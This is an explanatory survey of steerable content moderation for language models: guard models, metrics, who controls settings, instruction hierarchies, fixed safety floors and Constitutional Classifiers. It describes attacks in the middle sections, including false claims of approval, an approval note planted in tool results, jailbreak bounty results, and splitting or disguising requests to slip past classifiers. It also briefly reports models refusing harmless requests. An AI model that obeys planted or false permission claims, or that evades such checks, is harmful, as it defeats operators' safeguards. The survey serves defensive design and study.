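# Steerable LLM content moderation and its robustness to exploitation

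## What steerable moderation is and what robustness means for it

Content moderation for large language models (LLMs) means deciding which requests a model may answer and which of its answers may reach the user. In most moderation systems, the developers fix one definition of unsafe content during training. A steerable system lets somebody change that definition without retraining, for instance by adjusting a number or rewriting a paragraph of policy. Its verdicts should then change only where the new setting requires it.

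Steerable moderation lets a hospital allow its assistant to discuss anatomy and a game studio allow fight scenes. It also means that people seeking harmful content can try to change the rule used to judge a request, as well as disguise the request itself.

### Where moderation sits

A moderation system can act at three points. A guard model, which is a separate model that labels text as allowed or not, can check the user's prompt before the answering model reads it and check the response before the user sees it. The answering model can also refuse, as it learned to do in training. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani et al., 2025) points out that Meta, Google and OpenAI all offer guard models, which screen for harm categories that their makers chose in advance.

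Developers can combine these points. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) tested an arrangement in which a model drafts an answer, a filter labels the draft, and a refusal replaces any draft labelled unsafe. Hoover and colleagues tried a gentler approach, in which a guard model explains which rule the draft broke and the answering model then writes a second version.

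A prompt filter has to predict harm, while a response filter can check for it in the text already written. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses separate severity rubrics for prompts and responses. A prompt can also be offensive but safe to answer, such as an insult-filled request for a bread recipe. *SAFETYANALYST* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) judges only whether answering would be unsafe, so its evaluation leaves out three public datasets whose labels record whether the prompt itself is harmful. Two guard models can disagree about a prompt simply because they are designed to judge different things, so it is worth checking what each one judges before comparing their scores.

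### Counting the errors

Suppose 1,000 messages reach a guard model, and 100 of them violate the current setting.

| | Guard blocks | Guard allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violates the setting | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Permitted by the setting | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of blocked messages that really were violations: 80 of 125, or 0.64. Recall is the share of violations that the guard caught: 80 of 100, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

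F1 = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) = 0.71

Some authors multiply F1 by 100 and report 0.71 as 71. The miss rate is the share of violations that the guard lets through, here 20 of 100, or 20%. It equals 1 minus recall. Over-blocking is the share of permitted messages that the guard blocks, here 45 of 900, or 5%.

F1 is convenient, but it loses information by combining precision and recall into one number. Take another guard that catches only 64 of the 100 violations but blocks only 16 permitted messages. Its precision is 0.80 and its recall is 0.64, which gives the same F1 of 0.71, but it misses 36% of violations. The two guards would perform very differently in a children's product, and anyone worried about exploitation should check the miss rate before F1.

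F1 also depends on how common violations are in the test set, which matters for steerable systems because changing the setting changes what counts as a violation. In FlexBench, a benchmark built by Ding and colleagues, half the items are benign and the rest are split equally among four tiers of increasing severity. The strict setting prohibits everything above benign, so 50% of the items are violations. The loose setting prohibits only the top two tiers, so 25% are. A guard that misses 20% of violations and wrongly blocks 5% of permitted items under both settings would score an F1 of about 0.86 under the strict setting and 0.82 under the loose one, even though its error rates have not changed. A drop of four or five points between settings can therefore be an artefact of the test set, though much larger drops need another explanation.

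### One request, three standards

Consider a user who asks for a story about a sword duel in which the loser bleeds heavily and has a hand cut off.

A children's product should block a request for a bloody duel scene in which a hand is severed. Li and colleagues note in the SafetyAnalyst paper that a system for children may need stricter moderation of violent or sexual content than one for adults. An adult fiction site whose rules permit gore between adult characters should allow the same request. Zhang and colleagues wrote detailed instructions for an imaginary game studio that permit slurs, threats and graphic fights with blood and dead bodies, but exclude severed body parts. Those rules would allow the duel and the blood but not the severed hand.

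No fixed verdict suits all three. A guard that always blocks the request over-blocks on the fiction site. A guard that always allows it produces a miss on the children's product and another at the studio. Better training on a single standard does not help, since the customers disagree about the right answer. (The studio's case also shows a limit of filters. A filter that can only pass or block has no good option, whereas the answering model could write the duel and leave the hand attached. Zhang and colleagues call such requests "partial", and included 21 of them among the 200 prompts in their hand-written test set.)

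Zhang and colleagues argue that training a separate model for each customer is too expensive, given how varied customers are and how large post-training has become. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, add that deployment rules change faster than models can be retrained.

### Why developers want a setting

The papers on these systems all argue that one fixed standard fails, but they give different reasons, and each reason suggests a different kind of control.

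Zhang and colleagues start from pluralism, the idea that people hold differing values and that a model should be able to serve more than one set of them. For example, a publisher serving Arab and Islamic regions wants no alcohol in its stories, while a public prosecutor needs a frank discussion of why an attacker chose victims of one race. Norms also change over time. In SafetyAnalyst, Li and colleagues likewise want moderation to reflect the values of a particular community, along with the application and the regulations that apply to it. Neither team treats whose values should prevail as settled. Zhang and colleagues say this needs deliberation, and Li and colleagues leave it to future work to validate their approach on populations with differing values.

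Ding and colleagues consider a narrower disagreement. For example, the social platform X permits consensually produced adult content if the poster labels it properly, while some Reddit communities require posts fit for a general audience. On this view, everyone can rank content from mild to severe, and platforms differ only in where they draw the line. This is much simpler than pluralism and allows a much simpler control, but it leaves out some policies. The game studio can allow blood and ban severed limbs only if the scale ranks severed limbs as more severe, and a ban on alcohol in fiction hardly fits on a scale of harm at all. Ding and colleagues say their tiers are meant for controlled testing, not as a universal standard.

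Hoover and colleagues focus mostly on an organisation's own rules. Their main example is Air Canada, which was held legally responsible for refunds that its chatbot had mistakenly offered to customers. No standard list of harms includes refunds. The rules they collected include bans on giving discounts and discussing religion, and a requirement to send customers with budgets over $90,000 to the sales team. LPG describes the same need for a recruitment chatbot that must not discriminate and a financial adviser that must add regulatory disclaimers. It predicts that demand will grow as companies attach rules to individual tools and tasks that AI agents use. "Unsafe" now means little more than "against the policy in force".

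The papers have different motives, but each measures whether a model follows the setting in force, and none defines a standard of safety independent of that setting. In ordinary moderation, a guard model receives a text x and returns a verdict. Ding and colleagues write the steerable version as ŷ = G(x, τ), where τ is the deployment's chosen strictness, and they score the verdict against a correct label that also depends on τ. LPG replaces τ with a list of written rules and asks the guard to name the rules that the text breaks. Zhang and colleagues study a model that answers users, and they use "configured safety" to mean that its response follows the guidelines as currently configured.

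The second input also gives an attacker a second way to reach the system. The text's author controls what arrives through the content channel. The setting arrives through a separate steering channel, which someone else is supposed to control.

The settings themselves come in four kinds.

- In SafetyAnalyst, the setting is a group of numerical weights on different kinds of harm and benefit, which the system adds up into one score.
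- In FlexGuard, it is a threshold: the guard model gives each text a risk score from 0 to 100, and the deployment blocks everything at or above a chosen number.
- DynaGuard and LPG take a policy in plain language, which the guard model reads together with the text.
- Zhang and colleagues' framework, CoSA, places a plain-language description of permitted and prohibited content in the answering model's system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the conversation), and so changes what that model itself refuses.

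### Who holds the controls, and what the authors say about misuse

Zhang and colleagues propose the most restrictive arrangement. Safety experts inside the customer company write the configuration, the model's provider reviews it and may amend it, and the provider then returns an interface with the approved version built in. End users never have access to the adjustable model. Zhang and colleagues explain that a malicious user could otherwise supply an unethical configuration. They also warn that the flexibility could let people bypass ethical constraints, and they call for guardrails against this. Their review step is only a proposal, and they did not test how reliably a reviewer would notice a bad configuration.

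Li and colleagues expect developers to control SafetyAnalyst's weights. A developer can set them by hand to match a policy, or fit them to a sample of labels, perhaps from the product's customers. Fitting gives whoever supplies the labels some influence over the weights. The paper's impact statement acknowledges that someone could steer such a system towards harmful or biased preferences. It proposes continued dialogue and ethical scrutiny in response, which is reasonable for an impact statement but doesn't give developers a technical safeguard to implement.

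Ding and colleagues let whoever runs the deployment set the threshold, with a conservative default when nobody has specified a standard. They name two misuses: a government or company could use the guard for censorship, and an attacker could probe the boundary between allowed and blocked text to find ways past it. They recommend rate limits, monitoring for systematic probing, and human review of borderline cases, which are sensible measures against these misuses. But censorship involves a threshold that is too strict, and probing leaves the threshold unchanged, so neither misuse covers someone who loosens the threshold to let harmful material pass.

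When policies are written, Hoover and colleagues give control over them to the organisation that runs the application. The LPG paper describes policies from users, organisations or regulators without ranking the three, so a guard that follows its description could receive its rules from the person it is supposed to check. Both papers say little about misuse. Hoover and colleagues list limitations in how well explanations work in practice and the need for updates as new uses emerge. The LPG paper singles out over-blocking of legitimate speech, and its remedy is to have each verdict cite the rule behind it, so that an operator can find and repair a bad rule.

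The DynaGuard test set shows how far obedience to the written policy has become the goal. In its "Anti Safety" category, the policy explicitly allows content that might be classed as harmful in another context. The example given, anatomical terms in a medical setting, is harmless, and the category is a good test of whether a guard applies the policy. If a guard passes, written permission can override what it was trained to treat as harmful. The category was not designed to test whether such permission would also make the guard allow more dangerous content.

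### Four meanings of "robust"

Nearly all of these papers claim some form of robustness, but the word means different things in different papers. A builder who sees it in an abstract could easily choose a method that lacks the kind of robustness they need.

Ding and colleagues use "robustness" to mean *stable accuracy across settings*. They test a guard under strict, moderate and loose standards and look at its average and worst F1. A guard that scores high under one standard can do badly under another. Qwen3Guard, an existing guard model, scored 83.0 on prompts under the strict standard and 67.1 under the loose one, even with a suitable threshold picked for each. That gap is far wider than the few points that a change in the share of violations would produce in the example above. The texts stay the same under all three standards, and nobody is trying to fool the guard.

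LPG uses "robustness" to mean stability when a policy is reworded. Two versions of a policy that mean the same should yield the same verdicts. Shuffling the order of the rules lowered the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard model from 81.7% to an average of 74.2%, although the policy's requirements had not changed. A separate test removes the rule that a text violates to see whether the verdict changes accordingly. Neither test paraphrases the rules, so stability under rewording remains untested.

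In SafetyAnalyst, robustness means resistance to hostile content, which is text written to be misjudged under a setting its writer cannot change. Li and colleagues added 13,838 adversarial prompts to their training data for this purpose. On the public benchmark WildGuardTest, the finished system reached an F1 of 90.9 on ordinary prompts and 79.6 on adversarial ones. The weights stayed fixed throughout, so these figures cover only one setting and don't show whether the gap would widen under another.

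*Resistance to hostile steering* concerns cases where someone changes the setting itself, or the data that determines it, to get harmful content allowed. That person may be an authorised user acting in bad faith, an outsider who exploits a weakness in the system to change the setting, or someone who contributes skewed labels. None of the five teams gave an adversary control of the steering channel in their main experiments.

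Zhang and colleagues come closest to addressing this subject, but they blur different meanings of robustness. They list as a possible limitation of CoSA that text in a user's message could alter the safety configuration, which would be hostile steering through the content channel. They then conclude that their models are robust because their main model's average score on general safety benchmarks was 98.69 before their training and 98.72 after it. Those scores are evidence that the model still refuses harmful requests, but the benchmarks do not test whether a user can rewrite the configuration. Zhang and colleagues also suggest combining their method with training that teaches a model to rank the provider's instructions above the user's. This does address the problem, but they only expect the combination to work and report no test of it.

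These properties can conflict. A guard that applied every policy perfectly, however the operator worded it, would be accurate across settings and stable under rewording, but it would also permit everything under a policy that permits everything. Perfect steerability therefore offers no protection against hostile steering. That protection has to come from limits on who may change the setting, or from a floor, a set of prohibitions that no setting can relax.

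### The question to test

When an operator loosens a setting, more content gets through as intended, so it would be a mistake to count all of it as a safety failure. Robustness depends on whether changing a setting also makes exploitation easier, beyond the relaxation the operator wanted.

In the table of 1,000 messages, 100 were violations under the original setting, and the guard missed 20 of them. Suppose the operator now relaxes the rules on violence, which makes 40 of the 100 acceptable. The other 60 remain prohibited, and the guard's miss rate on them shows whether the change had unintended effects. If the guard missed 12 of those 60 before the change, its miss rate was 20%. If it still misses 12, the relaxation has had only the effect the operator intended. If it now misses 21, the miss rate on prohibited content has risen to 35%, and the increase of 15 percentage points is an unintended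 effect.

The comparison needs to use the same 60 messages before and after the change. Comparing overall miss rates would mix in the 40 messages whose status changed, which could hide the rise or show a false one. The comparison also needs to be run twice, once with ordinary messages and once with hostile ones. Under the looser setting, a guard might stay as accurate on plain requests but become much easier to fool, for example because a disguised request now only has to resemble something the operator has permitted.

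There is some reason to expect that loosening a guard will make it miss more of the messages that are still prohibited, at least with thresholds. If the guard gives each text a fixed risk score and the operator raises the score at which blocking begins, everything that passed before still passes, so these misses cannot decrease. With changes to weights or written policies, they could rise or fall, so the effect has to be measured.

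## Deciding who may change the settings, and how far

Anyone building a steerable system has to decide early who may change the settings, and which changes nobody may make.

### Five parties and what each can reach

The model provider has the widest access, since it trains the model, decides which settings exist and can overrule any customer. A mistake at this level affects every customer at once. The provider could also gain by loosening the rules, because refusals lose it business, or by quietly slanting the model's answers in its own favour. No technical barrier stops it from doing either, so outsiders mostly rely on its public commitments. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI's post about its published rules for model behaviour, mentions a commitment never to use system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity.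 Users would struggle to check this, because they normally can't see the system message.

A business customer builds a product on the model and usually wants to loosen some rules and tighten others, as the game studio does with blood and severed limbs. These changes can make an honest customer's product usable, but a dishonest customer could use a legitimate business as cover to obtain harmful material. Carelessness is probably a more common problem than dishonesty. For example, a publisher might copy the settings from its adult fiction site to an app for teenagers and allow content there that it never meant to.

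End users normally control only their own messages. Some want content that the setting forbids, and the danger is that a message changes the setting or is mistaken for permission to ignore it. Other changes may be harmless, such as when a parent wants a stricter assistant than the app's default. Letting users tighten a setting but never loosen it therefore seems sensible. This rule is easy to enforce with a score threshold, because blocking every score from 40 upwards always blocks at least as much as blocking from 60. It is much harder to enforce with a written policy, because nobody can reliably tell which of two policies blocks more just by reading them.

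The text a guard checks often comes from the end user, but it may also be a web page, a stranger's forum post or the model's own answer. Whoever wrote the text controls only the content channel, and gains if the text gets through. How much damage they can do depends on the kind of setting. The wording of a forum post can lower the post's own score, but it cannot change a threshold from 60 to 90. A guard that takes its policy as text is more exposed, because the policy and the post arrive in one prompt and the guard could treat part of the post as policy.

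The people whose labels determine the settings, as labels can in SafetyAnalyst, are easy to overlook because they never adjust the settings directly. Someone who wants certain content to pass can label it as harmless. To an outsider, manipulated labels look much like honest disagreement, so the manipulation could go unnoticed for a long time.

### Reviewing a customer's configuration

CoSA, by Zhang and colleagues, still has the most developed method for controlling access to the settings. A customer's safety expert proposes a configuration, and the provider reviews and edits it. The provider then places the approved text at the start of the system prompt and gives the customer its own endpoint, a connection to the model that always includes that text. The customer's users can reach the model only through this endpoint, so they can't bypass the configuration, but the provider still can't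 tell whether the customer is honest.

The public prosecutor's configuration, for example, permits frank discussion of racial bias in an attacker's choice of victims. A real prosecutor and an extremist group posing as one could submit identical text, and a reviewer who reads only that text would have to treat them alike.

A reviewer can handle many such cases by assuming the stated purpose is false and asking what the configuration would then permit. An impostor who obtains the game studio's configuration gets gory stories, which are easy to find anyway, so the provider can approve the configuration based on its text alone. If an impostor would get detailed help with something dangerous, the provider can't decide from the text alone and has to find out who the customer is and what it does.

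The review also covers only the moment of approval. Afterward, a customer can resell access to the approved endpoint or move it to a product with a different audience. The customer could also build its configuration from a template with blanks that its own users fill in, which would give them the access to the steering channel that the review was meant to prevent. A provider can forbid all of this by contract and refuse any configuration that leaves room for text from users, but it needs some monitoring after approval to know whether customers comply.

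Approving a configuration's text doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it, either. On Zhang and colleagues' hand-written benchmark, their best model still gave helpful answers that broke the configuration to 8% of prompts. It would make sense for a provider to test a configuration as well as read it. The test could follow the benchmark, which has 40 prompts for each configuration, covering allowed requests, forbidden requests and requests that mix the two.

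Steerable moderation appeals to customers partly because they can change its rules in an afternoon, and a week-long review removes much of that appeal. One compromise is to review only changes that permit something new, though somebody still has to work out whether a change to a written policy does so.

### Ranking instructions by their source

Under CoSA, end users can't edit the configuration, but the model receives both the configuration and their messages as text. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argue that many attacks succeed because models often give an untrusted user's text the same priority as the developer's system message. They propose ranking system messages above users' messages, and users' messages above text from third parties, such as web pages and the results of software tools. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked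 one.

In that scheme the application developer writes the system message. OpenAI has since put its own rules above the developer's, so the order is now system, developer, user. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier edition of the Model Spec, gives the ranking as platform, developer, user, then guidelines, with the model ignoring instructions in untrusted data by default.

Wallace and colleagues wanted the model to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones and ignore only those that conflict. If the system message sets up a car salesman bot, the model should comply with a request to speak Spanish but not with an order to sell a car for a dollar. To teach compliance, they took a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, placed its parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the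 top. To teach resistance, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the conflicting instruction.

They applied this to GPT-3.5 Turbo and report that defence against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained none. The trained models also sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests.

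A guard model needs a stricter version of this, since the text it judges should have no authority. Wallace and colleagues take this approach to summarising and similar fixed tasks, treating any instructions in a passage as part of the material to summarise. They advise developers to put the task in the system message and the outside text in a separate message, so that the model can tell them apart. A guard can use the same layout, with the policy in the system message and the judged text below it.

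Training a model to follow an instruction hierarchy makes it harder, but not impossible, for lower-priority instructions to override a setting. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models that, even after such training, can give a user's request more weight than the higher-priority system message.

A hierarchy also doesn't make a model good at following its settings. It determines which instruction the model should follow when two conflict, and most moderation decisions involve no such conflict. When a player asks the game studio's assistant for a bloody duel, the player isn't disputing the studio's rules. The model has to work out which parts of the scene the studio allows and write only those, and ranking the studio above the player doesn't help it do that.

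Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, which they believe OpenAI trained with an instruction hierarchy. Their score rises with helpful answers that respect the configuration, falls with helpful answers that break it, and stays the same for refusals. The model scored 0.281 without their prompting method, 0.251 when they put the configuration in its system prompt, and 0.222 when they added five worked examples. It seldom broke the rules, so the low scores came mainly from a shortage of helpful answers. The test covered only one model and didn't compare it with an otherwise identical model that lacked the hierarchy, so it can't show what the hierarchy contributed. It does show that such a model can be hard to override and still be bad at using permissions that a customer has legitimately granted.

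A hierarchy also offers no protection from whoever holds the higher rank. If a dishonest customer writes a bad configuration, a model that reliably obeys customers over users will apply it more faithfully.

### False claims of permission

A user can try to get around a setting without instructing the model, by claiming that someone has already approved the request. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested such claims in airline customer service, but a moderation system faces the same problem when a user writes that their employer has switched on the adult setting.

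In their system, an agent model talks to customers and can book, change or cancel flights. Before any change takes effect, a second model, the verifier, reads the conversation and the company's policy, then either allows the change or blocks it and explains what is missing. The test used 24 tasks in which the policy required a refusal, with GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier. The simulated customers claimed in one version that a supervisor had approved the request by phone, and in another that they had completed the identity checks and confirmations earlier. Kang and colleagues also planted a note in database search results saying that an administrator had given approval. They ran every task four times and counted it as a success only if all four runs ended correctly.

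| Tasks handled correctly, out of 24 | No verifier | Verifier with the policy | Verifier with the policy and a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false claim | 18 | 22 | 24 |
| Supervisor's approval | 18 | 21 | 21 |
| Checks already completed | 17 | 23 | 23 |
| Approval note in search results | 16 | 23 | 22 |

The verifier helped in every row. But when customers invented a supervisor, the version with a checklist got three fewer tasks right than it did with no attack, while the agent on its own got no fewer. Kang and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they say that the verifier preserves its refusal accuracy under attack. Differences of one or two tasks could easily be noise, and the verifier without a checklist even did slightly better under two of the attacks than under none.

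Kang and colleagues attribute the resistance to customers' false claims mainly to the verifier's instruction to trust only values that tool results confirm, not what the user says. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this rule, because the agent they compared against had no verifier at all. Still, the rule is a good one and easy to apply to moderation. If a user claims that their employer has switched on the adult setting, the system should look up the account and disregard the claim.

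A verifier has to read what users say without treating it as proof. When Kang and colleagues hid the conversation from the verifier, it let no booking changes through in 104 runs of tasks that called for one, because it no longer had evidence that customers had agreed to anything.

Tool results are not always trustworthy either, since they can contain text that an outsider wrote. In 96 runs with the planted note, booking changes went through in 11 without a verifier and in 2 with the checklist version. The note caused neither of those two, but Kang and colleagues warn that this resistance may be specific to the wording they tried. They recommend separating structured data (such as a customer's status field) from free text, marking the free text as untrusted, and blocking the action when it is unclear whether a field carries authority.

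The verifier also sometimes trusted the agent too readily. In another experiment, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, it accepted the agent's statement that a gift card would cover a fare difference, and the booking system then rejected the payment because the balance was too low. Moderation systems should apply the rule to the answering model too. If that model writes that the user is a verified doctor, the guard should not treat the statement as evidence that the user is one.

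### Floors

Reviews, rankings and checks on claims all limit who can change a setting. A floor limits how far anyone can change it. The simplest design runs two checks on every text, a fixed check F that never sees the setting and an adjustable check A that does, and blocks the text if either one flags it:

block(x, s) = F(x) or A(x, s)

Here x is the text and s is the setting. Whatever F flags stays blocked under every s, including one that permits everything. The system's miss rate on content that the floor prohibits therefore cannot exceed F's.

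Suppose 1,000 messages violate the floor and F misses 50 of them. Under a normal setting, A catches 40 of those 50, so 10 get through. If someone replaces the setting with one that permits everything, A catches nothing and all 50 get through. Without the floor, all 1,000 would get through, so the floor still prevents nearly all of the damage. But the hostile change multiplies the misses by five, and the 5% ceiling holds only for messages like the ones in the test. People who write messages to fool F will raise its miss rate, and A may no longer catch what F misses.

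The fixed check also blocks some messages it should allow, and no customer can correct these mistakes. If F wrongly flags a toxicologist's question, the question stays blocked even when the customer's settings permit it. If A wrongly blocks 5% of permitted messages and F wrongly blocks 0.5%, the combined system wrongly blocks between 5% and 5.5%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

When Zhang and colleagues added a second check by having their main model screen its own answers, helpful answers that broke the configuration fell from 5.2% to 3.0%, but helpful answers that respected it also fell, from 52.0% to 45.5%. The second check judged answers against the same configuration, so it did not enforce a fixed minimum standard, and a bad configuration would have loosened both checks at once.

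OpenAI builds something like a floor into the answering model. Its Model Spec separates hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, from defaults, which they can. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) tells the model to follow developers' and users' instructions except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer. This takes less compute than running a separate check, and the model can explain a refusal or offer an alternative. But the same model reads the adjustable instructions and enforces the fixed rules, so one prompt may make it fail at both. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. A builder who needs the guarantee in the formula has to run F separately.

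### Rules fixed at training

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a natural candidate for F, because customers cannot adjust them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted content. In its chemical weapons example, the constitution permits explaining high-school chemistry and restricts help with acquiring controlled chemicals. A language model writes sample prompts and answers for each category. Sharma and colleagues then train two classifiers on these samples, one to check what users send and one to check what the protected model writes.

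Like the policy that a steerable guard reads, the constitution is ordinary text, but editing it changes nothing until the provider has generated new samples and trained again. That rules out serving the game studio and the children's app with one classifier. It also leaves customers and users with no policy text to tamper with. (The provider can still move the score at which the classifiers block, so even this design has one setting to protect.)

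Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes. About 183 actively took part. They tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten questions in a set about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. A successful report could earn up to $15,000. Over an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), participants submitted 113 reports, none of which contained a method that got detailed answers to all ten questions.

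That prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would make it useless as a product. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked over 95% of a set of automatically generated attacks, while the model alone blocked 14%. But participants in the bounty programme never targeted that version, so the 2025 paper doesn't show that one system can withstand determined attackers and remain usable.

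Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) largely filled this gap in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They found that attackers could get past the older design by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces or by having the model disguise its answer, so their new classifier reads each answer together with its prompt. To reduce computation, they added a probe, a very small classifier that works from the answering model's internal activations. The probe checks all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of the total, to the larger classifier.

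People attacked four systems, this time with eight target questions. The table shows the number of "high-risk" attacks, those that got a system to answer more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Compute cost (older design = 100) | High-risk attacks found | Attack queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
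| Classifier that reads prompt and answer | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because there were so few successful attacks. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance alone. Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. The bounty programme found none for the two-classifier system either, but experts working outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The final system's 0.05% refusal rate is better compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own rebuilt version of the older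 design than with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, which they also cite.

All this work went into testing one set of rules in one narrow domain. To get the same assurance for a steerable guard, a team would have to repeat much of it for every setting customers might choose, which would be impractical. Fixed rules therefore suit a floor well. The floor covers a short list of severe harms, applies to every customer and seldom changes, so the provider can concentrate its testing there.

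Such a fixed check has to run on all traffic. The final system saves money because most traffic never reaches the larger classifier. If a builder copied that arrangement and put the adjustable check first, a permissive setting would clear harmful text before it reached the fixed check, which would no longer guarantee a minimum level of protection. The software also has to stop an answer once the check flags it. During the 2025 programme, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to depend on a software error that released up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) after the classifier had flagged an answer.

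Cunningham and colleagues also found that, on attack attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. A floor benefits in the same way if F and A work differently enough to miss different attacks, at least while the setting still lets A catch something.

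### Vetted access

Some professionals need material that a provider has good reason to keep from the public. With vetted access, the provider checks who a customer is and what it does, and ties a looser setting to that customer's account. This deals with impostors whom a configuration review can't detect. However, a prohibition that approved customers can go below is a strict default rather than a floor, and its strength depends on the vetting and on how well those customers protect their accounts. Prohibitions that should hold for everyone belong in F, with no exemptions.

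Vetting can shut out legitimate users. A university laboratory can produce an ethics approval and an institutional email address, but an independent researcher, a small newspaper or a clinic in a country where the provider has no staff may have nothing that the provider recognises. These users are also likely to suffer most from over-blocking, because their ordinary work resembles what the guard is designed to detect. Sharma and colleagues found that the rise in wrongful refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions than for general traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than their separate classifiers did. Even if the refusal rate across all traffic is only 0.05%, it could be much higher among chemists.

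Vetting need only cover the few permissions that an impostor could use to do serious harm. A customer can get permission for gory fiction, anatomy and frank discussion of prejudice without it, through an ordinary review of its configuration. OpenAI similarly says it adopts hard rules that could limit intellectual freedom only when it believes they are necessary. Making the guard more accurate near the boundary also reduces the number of people who need an exemption.

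That answers the objection for most users, but not for the independent toxicologist whose daily work falls inside the restricted area. A provider could offer such users narrower permissions, each covering a named task for a limited period. It could log how those permissions are used and accept a reference from a colleague instead of one from an institution. It should also let applicants appeal, and measure refusals separately for the professions most affected.

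## Setting weights on harms and benefits

Weights are the easiest of the four kinds of setting to inspect. In SafetyAnalyst, which Li and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, language models predict the harms and benefits that could follow if an assistant answered a prompt, and a short formula turns these predictions into a score. The weights appear only in the formula, so changing them doesn't change the predictions. When SafetyAnalyst blocks a prompt, someone can list every harm and benefit it counted and see how much each one contributed to the score.

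### Predicting the consequences

In an appendix, Li and colleagues go through an example in which a user asks how phishing scams work. SafetyAnalyst assumes that the assistant gives a helpful, specific answer. It then lists the stakeholders, meaning the people and groups the answer could affect, such as people at risk of phishing, businesses, and users of language models. For each stakeholder, it lists actions that could harm or benefit them, along with the effects of each action. For example, a scammer's fraud could damage a victim's reputation, and a company could use the answer to improve its security training.

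Every effect gets three labels. Its likelihood is low (under 30%), medium (30% to 70%) or high (over 70%). Its extent is minor, significant, substantial or major. Its timing is immediate or later. Harmful actions, but not beneficial ones, also fall into 16 categories, such as Deception, Self-harm and Child Harm, taken from an existing classification of government and company policies.

For harmful prompts, the resulting "harm-benefit tree" lists 15.0 stakeholders on average. Each stakeholder has 3.9 harmful actions with 3.6 effects per action, and 4.4 beneficial actions with 3.1 effects per action. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 210 harmful effects and 205 beneficial ones. The same calculation for benign prompts gives about 90 harmful effects and 185 beneficial ones. The number of harmful effects therefore distinguishes harmful prompts from benign ones fairly well, but the number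 of beneficial effects hardly does.

Two specialist models write the tree, one for harms and one for benefits. Li and colleagues first had five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, analyse about 19,000 prompts, which produced 18.5 million harm and benefit features. They then trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to imitate the results, because the harms and benefits together were too long for one model on their hardware. The pair analyses a prompt in two calls on one graphics processor, whereas GPT-4o needed 2,981 calls and cost $3.20. The pair is still slower than a guard model that only outputs a label.

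The trees contain many doubtful entries. Li and colleagues asked 40 people to judge samples of the specialist models' output, and the raters found 76.5% of the stakeholders plausible but only 54.4% of the harmful effects and 56.1% of the beneficial ones. They found GPT-4o's harmful effects plausible about as often (55.0%), so the specialists' small size is not the main problem. A total over hundreds of entries can still separate harmful prompts from benign ones if the mistakes are spread evenly, but it would be unwise to treat any single branch as a reliable explanation of the verdict.

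### The formula and its 28 weights

The harmfulness score H adds up the contributions of all the effects in the tree:

H = Σ w(action) × f(likelihood) × g(extent) × h(immediacy)

The sum runs over every stakeholder, every action affecting that stakeholder, and every effect of that action. For a harmful effect, w is the weight of the action's category, between 0 and 1. High likelihood, major extent and immediacy each multiply it by 1, and lower labels multiply it by less, so one harmful effect can add at most 1. For a beneficial effect, w is −1, and a separate group of weights determines how much the effect subtracts. The system blocks the prompt if H is above zero. Because the system adds the effects rather than averaging them, a longer list of harms or benefits counts for more.

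| What the weights apply to | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Categories of harmful action | 16 |
| Likelihood of harmful effects | 2 |
| Extent of harmful effects | 3 |
| Likelihood and extent of benefits | 5 |
| Timing, with one weight for harms and one for benefits | 2 |
| Total | 28 |

To choose the weights, Li and colleagues used 500 prompts from WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset, half of them labelled harmful and half benign. They converted each score into a probability that the prompt is harmful:

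P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^(−H))

They then searched for the weights, all between 0 and 1, that made the 500 labels most probable. A score of zero corresponds to a probability of 50%, so the cut-off is at zero.

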